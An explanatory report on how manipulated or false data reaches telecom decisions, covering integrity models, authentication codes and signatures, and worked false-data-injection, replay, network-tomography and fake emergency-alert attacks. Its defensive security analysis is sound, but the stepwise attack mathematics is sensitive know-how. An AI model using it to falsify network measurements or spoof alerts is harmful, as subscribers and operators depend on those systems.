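# Manipulated information in telecom decision-making, and the security controls that AI and conventional systems share

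## How information reaches a decision in a telecom network

A telecom network carries calls, messages and data between its subscribers and the rest of the world. In a mobile network, a phone exchanges radio signals with a base station on a nearby mast. A cable or microwave link, called the backhaul, connects the mast to the operator's other sites. A group of central computers, called the core network, checks each subscriber's identity and routes the traffic. The operator must constantly decide which cell should serve a moving phone, where to send a repair crew, and whether a burst of traffic comes from a concert or an attack. The people who make these decisions rarely look at the equipment itself. They work from numbers, logs and written reports, as do the programs that now make some of the decisions for them.

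Anyone who can alter the information behind a decision can influence the network without touching its controls. *Managing AI use in telecom infrastructures* (van der Vorst, Jelicic et al., 2020), a study by the consultancy Dialogic for the Dutch telecom regulator, notes that this danger is older than AI and that any use of data calls for information security. In this report, a decision-support system is any system, with or without AI, whose output a person or an automated process uses to choose an action. That person or process is the decision-maker.

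### A mast at night

Suppose an operator saves electricity by powering down a mast at night if its traffic falls below 50 Mbit/s (megabits per second), leaving the few remaining users to neighbouring masts. The mast has two sectors, each covering one direction, and each with a counter that measures its traffic. One night the counters read 40 and 30. All of this traffic also crosses the backhaul link, so that link's own counter reads 70, ignoring the small overhead that real links add. The mast is carrying 70 Mbit/s, so it should stay on.

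The numbers are invented, but Van der Vorst and colleagues listed night-time power saving among the uses of machine learning that operators and their suppliers had adopted or were developing by 2020. They also described how it could fail without an attacker. In their scenario, a power-management model shuts down a base station that has had no users for some time. A separate system that identifies neighbouring stations then fails. The other stations now appear to have less traffic than they really do, so the model shuts down more of them, and the outage spreads through the network.

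### Six stages from counter to command

A reading passes through six stages between the antenna and the power switch. At the source, equipment measures something or a person writes something down. Transport carries the reading over the operator's internal links to a management system. Storage keeps it with earlier readings, configuration settings and the inventory of equipment and its locations. In processing, a program adds the two sectors' readings, 40 and 30, and compares the sum with the threshold of 50. A program that wrongly compared each sector with the threshold separately would find both below it and recommend powering down a busy mast. Display shows the result to a person as a figure, a colour on a map or a line of advice. At the decision stage, a person or an automated system leaves the mast on or sends the command to power it down.

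In practice, a fully automatic system may skip the display, and one program's output often becomes another's source. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the data that modern radio networks produce, therefore advises treating predictions and recommended actions as data in their own right. A later program may reuse them and needs their age and degree of certainty.

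Five kinds of people could interfere with information on its way to a decision. An outsider has no relationship with the operator. A subscriber has a phone and a contract, and so can legitimately send signals into the network. A supplier provides equipment, software or computing capacity. An insider works for the operator and has authorised access, while an intruder has gained access without authorisation.

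| Stage | In the mast example | Who could touch the information |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Sector and backhaul counters | Subscribers, through the traffic and measurements their phones send; outsiders, through radio interference; suppliers, through the equipment's software; insiders and intruders with access to the equipment |
| Transport | Links from the mast to the management system | Outsiders who can reach an exposed link; intruders already inside the network; suppliers who lease out or maintain the link |
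| Storage | Database of readings and site records | Insiders with administrator rights; suppliers who host the database or whose applications share it; intruders |
| Processing | Program that adds and compares | Suppliers who write and update the program; insiders who can edit the threshold; intruders |
| Display | Screen in the operations centre | Insiders, intruders and suppliers with access to the screen's software |
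| Decision | Engineer or program that sends the command | Insiders; intruders with stolen passwords; outsiders who deceive the engineer by phone or e-mail; subscribers who file misleading complaints |

The research that Mayhoub and colleagues collected includes several of these routes. Attackers could take over a large number of phones and have them report false measurements, impersonate equipment on the link to a controller, or get a malicious application installed on the controller. The source is the difficult stage for an operator, because a mobile network depends on measurements from phones that the operator does not own. It needs those measurements because the phone is the only instrument at the user's location.

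### The places where information comes together

Telemetry means the measurements and logs that network equipment reports about itself and its traffic. It includes alarms, records of each device's configuration, and performance counters like those on the mast. Much of it goes to the network operations centre, where staff monitor the network around the clock and respond to faults. Many operators also run a security operations centre to look for attacks.

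Staff there also work from trouble tickets, which customers or employees open when something fails. A ticket is mostly free text. ETSI's *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025), a report from the European telecom standards body, lists the usual contents as a description of the problem and the steps already taken. Whoever opens the ticket may file it under "other" or the wrong heading. A language model can read the text and pick the team to handle the ticket, and the operator can later feed the solution back to the model. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, a trade-press account of an industry survey, reports that some operators estimate they could resolve 95% of tickets without human intervention, given enough automation.

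Two functions in 5G networks turn raw data into advice. The network data analytics function (NWDAF), which is part of the core, subscribes to events from the core functions that handle subscribers' movements, connections and permissions. It can also use data from the operator's management systems and from outside applications. Its outputs include warnings about devices that behave oddly, such as a phone that turns up in an unexpected place or seems to be taking part in an attack meant to overload a service. Management data analytics (MDA) has a wider scope and can combine the NWDAF's results with performance figures, alarms, configuration data and reports on service quality. It then produces statistics or predictions, a likely root cause for a fault and, in some cases, a recommended action. A false reading in the raw data can therefore reach the operations centre as a diagnosis that no longer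 shows the original number.

The radio side has a newer arrangement called Open RAN (RAN stands for radio access network, the masts and the computers that run them). It splits the base station into parts that different suppliers can build, with published interfaces between them. It also adds two controllers that run add-on applications. Applications on the faster controller, called xApps, work on a cycle of 10 milliseconds to one second. An xApp subscribes to certain measurements, the base station sends them at intervals or when a specified condition occurs, and the xApp can send a control message back over the same interface. Applications on the slower controller, called rApps, take more than a second. They use counters, alarms and configuration records from the whole network, and can send policies to the xApps. A decision about a mast at night can wait a few minutes, so it suits an rApp.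 Third parties may supply both kinds of application, so their code can be part of the processing stage.

### Which of these use AI

A conventional system is an information system that follows rules people wrote, while an AI application, such as a language model, has learned its behaviour from data. Van der Vorst and colleagues explain the difference with the expert systems of the 1980s, whose designers had to enter every rule by hand, so the systems could not handle situations the designers had left out. A machine-learning system derives its rules from examples. For the mast, "power down below 50" is a conventional rule. A program that has learned from months of traffic to predict the next hour's load is an AI application, even if it passes its prediction to the same fixed rule.

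A component's name does not indicate whether it uses AI. An NWDAF may contain a part that derives analytics, a part that trains machine-learning models, or both. ETSI describes AI as something that MDA can use, so some versions may not use it. ETSI also considers older forms of machine learning good enough for many telecom tasks, including sorting tickets, without generative AI (the kind that writes text or code).

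Open RAN applications can use conventional optimisation, neural networks or language models, and Mayhoub and colleagues describe energy-saving examples of each. GreenRAN uses mathematical optimisation to switch off underused radio units. An rApp by Kim and colleagues uses a neural network to forecast how busy a cell will be and how many phones will connect to it, then turns cells on or off accordingly. In a system by Bimo and colleagues, one language-model agent turns an operator's stated goal into network settings, and another analyses the results of past attempts to improve the next one. All three applications rely on network measurements, so false measurements can cause errors in any of them, though the errors may be quite different.

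Estimates of how much operators had automated by 2026 conflict. The usual scale, from the telecom industry association TM Forum, runs from Level 0 (manual) to Level 5 (fully autonomous). In the association's survey of 125 people at 80 companies, published in March 2026, 21% put their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. The survey also found that 32% of operators had brought generative AI into network operations. The association placed most operators between Levels 2 and 3. Fierce Network reported these figures alongside an Accenture study in which 79% of operators were still at Level 0 or 1.

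The lower estimates look more believable for whole networks. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* places most operators worldwide at Level 1 or 2, based on scores that 45 operators gave themselves between 2024 and 2026. Self-scoring should make the results too high, if anything. IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks* gives an average of 1.9, with 6% of operators at Level 4. In Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026), an executive at the software company Blue Planet said that one very large North American carrier had privately admitted to being between Levels 1 and 2. Blue Planet sells automation software and has some interest in operators feeling behind, but TM Forum itself has found its own scoring tool too subjective.

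Individual tasks also differ widely from the average. In Bain's figures, optimising energy use scored 3.9 out of 5, among the highest scores, while managing changes to the network scored 1.9. The mast decision is therefore among those that operators have automated most. It need not be an AI decision, though. TM Forum's *Assessing CSPs progress towards Level 4 autonomous networks* places the shift from "human-defined automation processes" to autonomous decision-making at Level 4, which implies that much of the automation below that level still follows rules that people wrote. The balance is shifting towards AI. In November 2026, *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) described operators pushing to deploy agentic AI, systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks, while the most advanced models were exposing new security risks.

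### Who acts on the output

Whether a false reading causes harm depends partly on what comes between a system's output and the action taken on it. Van der Vorst and colleagues describe several such arrangements for AI, which apply equally well to conventional systems.

In an open loop, the system advises and a person acts. The person can reject the advice or check it against other information. If the system recommends powering down the mast, an engineer can check the backhaul counter, see that it reads 70, and leave the mast on. In a closed loop, the system acts directly, and people can intervene only by switching it off. A ten-line script and a neural network both form closed loops if they power down masts without human approval.

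A rule-constrained closed loop also acts directly, but within hard limits. If an action would break a limit, the system either does not carry it out or shuts itself off. The study's example is a self-driving car that makes an emergency stop in an unsafe situation. For the mast, the limit might forbid powering down while the backhaul link carries more than 50 Mbit/s. The limit's reliability depends on its own input, so a limit that also used the sector counters would be affected by any error in them.

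In the study, "human-in-the-loop" means only a system that acts directly while a person can stop or adjust it, like a self-driving car whose driver keeps both hands on the wheel. One example is a system that gives an engineer five minutes to cancel a shutdown. Other writers use the phrase more loosely, for any system that needs human approval. MobiLLM, a group of language-model agents in the survey by Mayhoub and colleagues, plans responses to attacks and carries them out only after a person agrees, which makes it an open loop by the Dialogic definitions. If the engineer is busy or asleep, an open-loop system does not act, but a human-in-the-loop system goes ahead with the shutdown.

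A second AI system can also check the first one's decisions, or several systems can make the same decision separately and act only if they agree, as navigation computers in aircraft do.

Van der Vorst and colleagues judge the risk greater when a system can act directly, though they doubt that people can always follow events closely enough to intervene. Speed is one reason. T-Mobile's network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a single winter storm in January 2026, according to Fierce Network, and it is hard to imagine engineers reviewing each one. Another reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. It can make an open loop, in which a person decides, work in practice like a closed loop, in which the system acts directly.

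### Three security goals

Security specialists usually sort the possible harms under three goals. Confidentiality means that only authorised people and systems can read the data. It matters even for traffic counters, because detailed network measurements can reveal how subscribers move around and which services they use. Availability means that data and systems work when somebody needs them, so a counter that stops reporting is a small loss of availability and a mast that stops working is a larger one.

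Integrity means that nobody has changed the data or the system without authority. Someone who secretly lowers a sector counter violates integrity, and if the mast then powers down, its users lose availability as well. Van der Vorst and colleagues also use the word to cover accuracy. In one of their examples, a maintenance model uses moisture sensors in the ground to predict when cables will corrode. With no tampering involved, a sensor breaks and keeps sending the same value. The model treats the value as genuine, and the operator discovers the corroded cable too late.

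## What it means for data to be intact, authentic and true

The soil-moisture sensor that kept sending the same value would pass many security checks. Nobody had altered its readings, and they came from the sensor identified as their source, but they were wrong. Security specialists often use the single word "integrity" for all three properties: being unaltered, coming from the stated source, and being correct. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), an analysis from Germany's federal information-security office, defines integrity as a guarantee that data are complete, correct and free of tampering. An operator has to separate these properties because a measure that secures one may not secure the others.

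Data is intact if nobody has changed it without authority, authentic if it comes from the source it names, and true if it matches the world. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a reference work for people who write internet standards, makes similar distinctions. Its term "data integrity" concerns only whether the values have been changed, either by accident or without authority. "Data origin authentication" confirms the source, and "correctness integrity" means that the information the values represent is accurate. A separate term, "source integrity", covers how trustworthy the source is, which confirming its identity does not establish.

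Each property can hold without the other two. Suppose the first sector of the mast is carrying 40 Mbit/s. If an impostor sends the value 10 in the counter's name and the message arrives unchanged, it is intact but neither authentic nor true. If an intruder gets into the counter and changes the stored reading to 10 before the counter sends it, the message is authentic, but the reading is neither intact nor true. Now suppose the counter is stuck at 0, and a technician who has no permission to edit readings measures 40 with a handheld meter, overwrites the 0 and sends the new figure in the counter's name. That figure is true but neither intact nor authentic.

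A receiver usually checks integrity and authenticity together because, as Shirey points out, nobody can verify where a message came from if someone has altered it on the way.

### Authentication codes and signatures

The simplest checks guard against accidents. In a parity check, the sender counts the ones in the binary form of a reading and adds a bit that records whether the count is odd or even. The number 40 is 101000 in binary, which has two ones, so the count is even. If noise on the link flips one bit, the count becomes odd and the receiver notices. If two bits flip and change 40 to 10, which is 001010, the count stays even and the parity check misses the error. A cyclic redundancy check catches many more accidental errors, but it uses no secret, so anyone who changes the message on purpose can calculate a new check value to match.

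A message authentication code adds the missing secret, a key that the counter and the management system share. The key is a long random number. The counter puts the key *k* and the message *m* through a published formula and sends the result, *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*), with the message. The management system repeats the calculation on the message it received and compares its result with *t*. Someone who changes 40 to 10 without knowing *k* cannot work out the matching code.

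A matching code shows that the message is intact and that someone with the key produced it. It does not show which key holder did so, because the management system also has the key and could have calculated the same code. If the operator and the counter's supplier both hold the key and later disagree about what the counter reported, they cannot use the code to resolve the dispute.

A digital signature uses two linked keys. The signer keeps the private key and makes the public key available to everyone. To sign a message, the signer puts it through a hash function, which reduces a message of any length to a short value, and then transforms that value with the private key. Anyone can check the result with the public key.

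Small numbers can show how this works in RSA, a widely used method. In this example, the hash of a message is the sum of its digits, so the hash of "40" is 4. To sign the message, the counter raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The private key is 7 together with 33, and the public key is 3 together with 33. The receiver raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. This equals the digit sum of "40", so the signature is valid. If someone has changed the message to "10", the digit sum is 1 and the check fails.

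This miniature version is not secure. The digits of "13" also add up to 4, so an attacker could substitute that value and the signature would still be valid. The mast would then appear to carry 13 + 30 = 43 Mbit/s, and the power-saving rule would shut it down. A real hash function makes it impractical to find a second message with the same hash. An attacker could also factor 33 into 3 × 11 and calculate the private key, so real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

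A valid signature shows that the message is intact and that someone with the private key signed it. Shirey requires that the signature be under the signer's sole control. An intruder who steals the key can sign messages that also pass the check.

Neither method checks whether the message is true. A faulty counter can sign a reading of 10 when the true count is 40. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2025) introduces the World Wide Web Consortium's specifications for digital credentials, such as electronic diplomas and driving licences. Most of these specifications had become web standards by May 2025. In the data model for these credentials, W3C separates verification from validation. Verification establishes that a credential is an authentic and current statement by its issuer, but W3C warns that this does not make the claims in it true. The recipient must then validate the claims by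 their own rules, which include deciding whether to trust this issuer on this subject.

### Biba: levels of trust

Kenneth Biba's model, one of the two classical models of integrity, turns that decision about trust into fixed rules. He set it out in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written for a US Air Force project to build a secure shared computer. Military systems already gave people and files security levels to keep secrets from people without clearance. Biba used a database of interstate transport routes to show what these levels missed. Many unimportant programs need to read the database, so it cannot be secret. Yet military logistics would depend on it in an emergency, so very few people should be able to change it. An operator's register of mast sites needs much the same protection.

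Biba therefore proposed a separate integrity level for each file and each process (a running program). A file's level depends on the damage sabotaging it could do. A process gets the lowest level its task requires, within the range for which its user is trusted. Under the strict version of the policy, a process may read only files at its own level or higher, and write only to files at its own level or lower. It may call only processes at its own level or lower, so that an untrusted program cannot call a trusted one. For a process at a medium level, the rules on files are as follows.

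| Level of the file | May the process read it? | May the process write to it? |
|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | No |
| Medium | Yes | Yes |
| Low | No | Yes |

The ban on reading downwards is meant to prevent indirect sabotage, which Biba compared to poison hidden in food. Reading a file does not damage that file, but a trusted program that reads an attacker's bad data can then corrupt an important file the attacker never touched.

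Together, the two rules block this route however many steps it has. Let L(*x*) be the level of *x*, and suppose that process *p* reads file *a* and then writes file *b*. The reading rule requires L(*p*) ≤ L(*a*), and the writing rule requires L(*b*) ≤ L(*p*), so L(*b*) ≤ L(*a*). The same holds for every later step, so information can never reach a file with a higher level than the one it started in.

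The drawback is that a process loses access to a great deal of data. An operator would presumably give measurements from subscribers' phones a low level, so a program trusted to switch masts off could never read them.

Biba's low-water-mark policy lets a process read any file, but after each read the process's level becomes the lower of its own level and the file's, or min(L(*p*), L(*a*)). Suppose the power-saving program starts at the high level. It stays high after reading the site register, which is also high, drops to medium after reading the medium-level sector counters, and drops to low after reading one phone's report. It may then no longer send commands to the mast's high-level controller, and the only way to restore its level is to restart it. Biba conceded that the policy had "rather disagreeable behavior", because a program could lock itself out of the files it was supposed to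 change.

Another version, the ring policy, keeps the limit on writing but lets a process read anything, so the program must check its own input. This seems the closest fit for a telecom network, which needs low-trust data, but its protection depends on how good those checks are. Biba also described a variant of the low-water mark that blocks nothing and only records the lowest level of information that could have influenced each file. This resembles later provenance records, which show where data came from and what happened to it on the way.

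In all these versions, people have to assign the integrity levels, and the protection is no better than their judgement. Biba defined integrity as keeping to a set code of behaviour and stated that this implies nothing about the quality of the code. A foolish power-saving rule that nobody can tamper with has integrity in this sense. A moisture sensor assigned a high integrity level would keep it after breaking, since the policies include no check on whether a reading makes sense.

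### Clark and Wilson: transactions and cross-checks

David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented the other classical model in April 1987, in a paper arguing that security research had served the military's interest in confidentiality and neglected the integrity that companies needed. They took their main ideas from the way companies prevent fraud and mistakes in their accounts. The attention the paper drew prompted a workshop that October, which NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records.

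Their first idea was the well-formed transaction. Users may change important data only by running approved programs, each of which takes the data from one valid state to another, much as a bookkeeper must enter every payment in two accounts that balance. To raise the power-down threshold from 50 to 60, an engineer would run a program that checks that 60 is in the permitted range, changes the setting, and adds the old value, the new value and the engineer's name to a log that nobody can rewrite.

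Separation of duty divides a task among several people. In a purchasing department, one employee approves the order, another records the delivery and a third authorises the payment, so paying for goods that never arrived would require collusion. Similarly, the person who certifies a program as correct may not run it. Clark and Wilson relied on this division to keep records consistent with the real world, which a computer cannot inspect directly.

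Integrity verification procedures test whether data is in a valid state at a given moment. On the mast, such a procedure could add the two sector readings and compare the total with the backhaul counter. Normally the sectors' 40 and 30 add up to the backhaul's 70. If someone lowers the first sector's reading to 10, the total drops to 40 and no longer matches, though the test cannot identify which counter is wrong. An attacker who also lowered the backhaul reading to 40 would pass the test. False data injection works on this principle, with an attacker feeding chosen false values into a system that estimates the network's state from measurements.

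Clark and Wilson's model also handles data from outside the system, which Biba's strict policy bars more trusted processes from reading. An approved program must either convert this input into valid data or reject it. For a phone's signal report, the program might discard physically impossible values and compare the rest with reports from nearby phones. The comparison works against a single phone sending false reports, but much less well against an attacker who controls most of the phones in the area.

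### Four hard cases

No signature or access rule would have helped with the broken moisture sensor, because its readings were intact and authentic. They may even have been true until the soil became wetter or drier than the value at which the sensor had stuck. After that, the data still had integrity by the narrow definition, but not by that of Berghoff and colleagues, because it was no longer correct. Van der Vorst and colleagues suggest installing redundant sensors or giving the model more and different information. Different information is probably the better protection, since two identical sensors in the same wet trench could fail in the same way. Rainfall records, for example, would at least show that the ground should be getting wetter.

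A false entry signed by an insider is harder to classify. Suppose a technician records that a mast has a new backup battery and signs the entry without visiting the site. The entry is authentic, and nobody has altered it since. Whether it is intact depends on what "authority" means. The technician had permission to write entries in the register but surely not to invent them, and an access-control system can enforce only the permission to write. The signature makes it hard for the technician to deny writing the entry later. To catch the false entry before the next power cut, the operator needs separation of duty, with a second person inspecting the battery, though this fails if the two collude.

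In a replay, an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later. At 3 a.m. on Tuesday, the first sector's counter signs a reading of 12. On Friday evening, the attacker blocks the current reading of 40 and sends Tuesday's message in its place. The signature is valid, the total comes to 12 + 30 = 42, and the mast powers down with 70 Mbit/s of traffic on it. The reading was true on Tuesday but does not describe Friday's traffic. Shirey notes that authentication of origin covers data from any time in the past, so a receiver has to check freshness separately. The counter can include the time or a running number in the signed part of the message, and the receiver can reject anything old or already seen. *User-based Security Model (USM)* (Blumenthal and Wijnen, 2002) uses separate modules for authentication and timeliness in the security design for SNMPv3, a protocol that carries management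 information between network equipment and the systems that supervise it.

Selective omission requires no false statement. Suppose the power-saving program averages four readings of the mast's total traffic over an hour: 62, 70, 45 and 41. The average is 54.5, so the mast stays on. If an attacker deletes the 70, the average of the other three is about 49.3 and the mast powers down. Every remaining reading is intact, authentic and true, but the set is no longer complete, and checks on single messages cannot establish completeness. Shirey therefore distinguishes a service that protects each message by itself from one that protects a stream, which also tries to detect deleted, inserted or reordered messages. If the counter numbers its readings before signing them, the receiver will see that the second one is missing. Numbering does not help when the selection happens before the records are numbered.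 A manager who decides which customer complaints to log can leave out the awkward ones and still produce a file with no missing numbers. Only a comparison with another source, such as the call centre's phone records, would expose the omission.

### Manipulation, error, bias and drift

The broken sensor and the replayed reading both lead to a bad decision, but only the replay involves an adversary. Manipulation means that someone deliberately alters, invents, repeats or withholds data to influence a decision. An error is a wrong value that nobody intended, such as a typing mistake or a stuck sensor. Berghoff and colleagues cite research in which as many as 30% of the labels in a data set, the "correct answers" a model learns from, were wrong by accident. They also warn that data from a trustworthy source, protected against tampering in transit, may have been wrong or manipulated before it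 was sent.

Bias is a fault in a collection of data, and it can occur even if every item is true. Berghoff and colleagues call training data biased when it does not match the true distribution, the mix of cases that really occurs. For example, a model that learns to forecast traffic for a mast beside a university from 100 nights, all in the summer holidays, will forecast too little traffic once the students return. Someone could produce the same data set on purpose by selectively omitting the term-time nights. A lopsided data set is not always a fault, though, since developers sometimes include extra examples of rare situations so that the model learns to handle them.

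Drift occurs when the world changes but the data, or a rule based on it, stays the same. Van der Vorst and colleagues give the example of a system that has learned what normal traffic looks like and blocks whatever seems suspicious. When a new web browser comes out that uses a new protocol, the system blocks its users because it has never seen such traffic, although nobody has done anything wrong. Rules that people write can go out of date in the same way. A threshold of 50 Mbit/s may have been sensible when light traffic meant a few people scrolling on their phones. If thousands of burglar alarms, each sending very little data, later rely on the same mast, the rule will cut them off at night.

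An operator can seldom tell from a single suspicious value what caused it. If a sector counter reads 10, it may have been hacked, it may be faulty, or the evening may be quiet. The cause matters because attackers, unlike accidents, can adapt to the defence. Averaging several sensors works well against faults that strike them independently, but an attacker who knows about the averaging can alter several sensors at once. Similarly, a cyclic redundancy check works well against noise on a cable, but an attacker can recalculate the check value to match the altered data.

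## False data in systems without AI

Neither the check that compares the mast's sector readings with its backhaul counter nor the attack that defeats it uses a learned model. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) described the attack for electricity grids, where a control centre estimates the whole grid's condition from scattered meters. The paper's argument also applies to the mast.

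### How false readings pass a consistency check

The operator wants to know the true traffic in the two sectors, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which together form the state, *x*. The three counters supply the measurements, *z*, each with a small error, *e*:

- first sector counter: *z*₁ = *x*₁ + *e*₁
- second sector counter: *z*₂ = *x*₂ + *e*₂
- backhaul counter: *z*₃ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *e*₃

Liu and colleagues write all such equations together as *z* = H*x* + *e*. H is a matrix, a table of numbers that shows how each measurement depends on the state. For the mast, its rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). For a grid, H depends on which lines connect which points and on the lines' electrical properties.

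With three measurements and two unknowns, the equations rarely have an exact solution. The control centre therefore chooses the state that minimises the sum of squared differences between the actual measurements and those the state would produce. If all the meters are equally accurate, this least-squares estimate is *x̂* = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ*z*, where Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns swapped. The remaining differences, *z* − H*x̂*, are called the residual. A broken meter's reading is usually inconsistent with the others and makes the residual large, so the centre raises an alarm when the length of the residual, ‖*z* − H*x̂*‖, exceeds a threshold. Engineers set the threshold from the meters' normal errors, accepting a small chance of false alarms.

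Suppose an attacker lowers the first sector counter from 40 to 15 Mbit/s. The sectors now add up to 45, which is 25 less than the backhaul reading of 70. The estimate spreads this difference evenly over the three readings, about 8.3 each, and puts the sectors at 23.3 and 38.3. The length of the residual is √(3 × 8.33²), or about 14.4, so a threshold of 5 would trigger the alarm. If the attacker also lowers the backhaul counter by 25, the three readings agree and the power-saving rule shuts down a mast that is carrying 70 Mbit/s.

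| What the attacker lowers | Readings | Estimated total | Residual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40, 30, 70 | 70 | 0 | Mast stays on |
| First sector counter | 15, 30, 70 | 61.7 | 14.4 | Alarm |
| First sector and backhaul counters | 15, 30, 45 | 45 | 0 | Mast wrongly powers down |

In general, an attacker chooses an error *c* for the estimated state and adds *a* = H*c* to the measurements. On the mast, *c* is (−25, 0), so H*c* is (−25, 0, −25). With the false measurements, the estimate becomes (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ(*z* + H*c*), which equals *x̂* + *c* because (HᵀH)⁻¹ and HᵀH cancel. The new residual is (*z* + H*c*) − H(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − H*x̂*, the same as before, however large *c* is. Accurate counters would also show 15, 30 and 45 on a quieter night, so a test of whether the readings agree with one another cannot distinguish that night from the attack.

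Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) showed in the journal version of their paper that an attacker can also exploit the errors that the threshold tolerates. When traffic is already close to the limit, one false counter is enough to power down the mast. Suppose the sectors carry 30 and 22, a total of 52. Lowering only the first counter, by 8, gives a residual of 4.6, just below the threshold of 5. The estimated total falls to 49.3, and the mast powers down.

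### What the attacker must know and control

The larger attack requires knowing H and controlling the right meters, which on the mast means two of the three counters. An attacker who can't control the backhaul counter must add to one sector's count whatever they subtract from the other's, for example by reporting 15, 55 and 70. The total stays at 70 and the mast stays on, but the false counts would mislead a program that balances phones between the sectors.

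An attacker does not necessarily need to control many more meters to falsify data in a larger network. Liu and colleagues simulated a standard model grid with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters. In most cases, an attacker who controlled 10 meters could set one chosen part of the grid's estimated state to any false value.

Liu and colleagues acknowledged that these are strong requirements. A grid's configuration changes often because of maintenance and breakdowns, and normally only the control centre knows it. Many meters are in substations with physical protection. The linear equations are a simplification that becomes less accurate in large grids. Experienced staff might also notice that something is wrong, but only in an open loop.

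Later researchers dropped the assumption that the attacker knows H. In *Subspace Methods for Data Attack on State Estimation*, Kim, Tong and Thomas (2014) agreed that such information is hard to get and had the attacker learn the pattern of normal readings from past measurements. Someone who watched the mast's counters for a few nights would notice, without a network diagram, that the third always equals the sum of the other two. In *Topology Learning Aided False Data Injection Attack without Prior Topology Information*, Higgins, Zhang and colleagues (2021) criticized earlier work for assuming full knowledge "without clear justification", then showed how quickly an attacker could learn a grid's layout from its power flows.

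Learning takes time, though, and the network may change in the meantime. *Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) notes that a model grid with 118 junctions produces 490 measurements at each moment, and that the basic learning method needs observations from far more than 490 moments. The paper offers another method for shorter observation periods. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* (2026) treats this kind of "blind" attack as a worst case and notes that the attack weakens if the attacker has few samples, sees only some meters or relies on outdated data.

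Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold*, call the blind attack the most realistic threat to modern grids because it needs little information. They worked out what the attacker must learn if the linear equations hold and every line has a meter. The meters' readings can be checked against one another only around closed loops. The grid with 118 junctions has 186 lines and 69 independent loops, which give 69 checks on 186 readings. An attacker who knows the loops and the relative electrical properties of their lines can construct every false reading that would pass these checks. A line that belongs to no loop has no check. Using 186 past observations, their method recovered the structure of the checks with more than 99% accuracy when measurement noise was up to about 6%. At 10% noise, its accuracy was about 91%, compared with 84.5% to 87.3% for older methods.

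Real grids follow nonlinear equations, which make the attack harder. According to *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026), attacks based on the linear model are more likely to set off the alarm, while a reliable attack on the nonlinear model requires the operator's estimate of the grid's state, which is hard to obtain. Higgins and colleagues had reported success against the nonlinear model using power flows alone, but Li and colleagues object that the method also needs voltages and consider attacking the nonlinear model using measurements alone an unsolved problem.

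This last objection is weak in the case of the mast, because traffic does add up. Access is the more serious obstacle, since the attacker has to falsify counters on two separate devices or break into the database that stores both readings.

An operator can also compare each sensor reading with that sensor's history. Sokolov, Chepurna and colleagues tested this in *Detection of Hidden Data Manipulations Using Statistical Steganalysis for Decision Support* (2026), using recordings of 36 attacks on a water-treatment test plant. In 12 of the attacks, every false value stayed close enough to the 30-day average to look normal. Their detector combines statistical tests with a search for disturbances in how sensors round their values. On a measure that penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms, it scored 90.1 out of 100 overall and 84.3 on the 12 stealthy attacks. The best neural network they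 tried scored higher overall (93.0) but lower on the stealthy attacks (78.6).

The detector's false-alarm rate was 7% in calibration. If that rate applies to each block of readings, about eight and a half minutes long, staff would face about a dozen false alarms a day.

### Genuine measurements that blame the wrong link

An attacker can mislead an operator without falsifying any reading. Operators cannot always measure every link directly, partly because some links belong to other companies. They can instead use network tomography, in which monitoring computers send test packets along several paths and a program works out the delay on each link from the total delay on each path. Zhao, Lu and Wang, in *Measurement Integrity Attacks against Network Tomography*, model this with the same kind of linear equation, *y* = R*x*, where *y* is the path delays, *x* is the link delays, and R records which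 links each path uses.

In their example, a malicious computer controls link 1. There are four paths, and normal delays are close to zero.

| Path | Links used | Measured delay during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 ms |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 1,000 ms |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 0 ms |
| 4 | 2 and 4 | 0 ms |

The malicious computer delays only the packets on path 2. In the only solution to the equations, link 3 causes the whole delay, so the operator will look for a fault on link 3, which is working properly. Encryption and signatures do not help, because the packets arrive unaltered and the measured delay of one second is accurate. The error comes from the program's false assumption that a link treats all packets alike.

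Zhao and colleagues simulated the attack on the layout of a real internet provider's network with 108 nodes and 152 links. As the attackers' coverage of the measured paths rose from 70% to 80%, their success rate against a chosen link rose from 28% to 67%. A test for contradictions between paths caught every attack in which at least one measured path through the blamed link avoided the attackers, but it missed the rest because they created no contradictions. *Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements* (2025) shows how operators can calculate in advance which links they could still assess correctly if an adversary corrupted a given number of path measurements.

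### False emergency alerts

The decision-maker may also be a member of the public. In the United States, the authorities can send an emergency alert to every phone in an area. On 4G (LTE) networks, masts broadcast the alert in the same way as the technical information that phones need before they can log on, so a phone may receive the alert before the mast has proved its identity.

In *This is Your President Speaking* (2019), Lee, Lee and colleagues built transmitters that imitated a phone mast and sent false Presidential Alerts, the one type of alert that users could not switch off. They kept the phones in a shielded box so no one else would receive the messages. All nine models they tested, from five manufacturers, displayed the alert.

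An idle phone chooses the station with the strongest signal. If that station is false, the phone tries to log on five times before giving up. This takes about 42 seconds, long enough for the station to send as many as 262 false alerts. When the false signal was 6 decibels stronger than the real one, or about four times as powerful, the attack worked on idle phones more than 90% of the time. A phone in active use was harder to reach because the false station first had to break the phone's existing connection.

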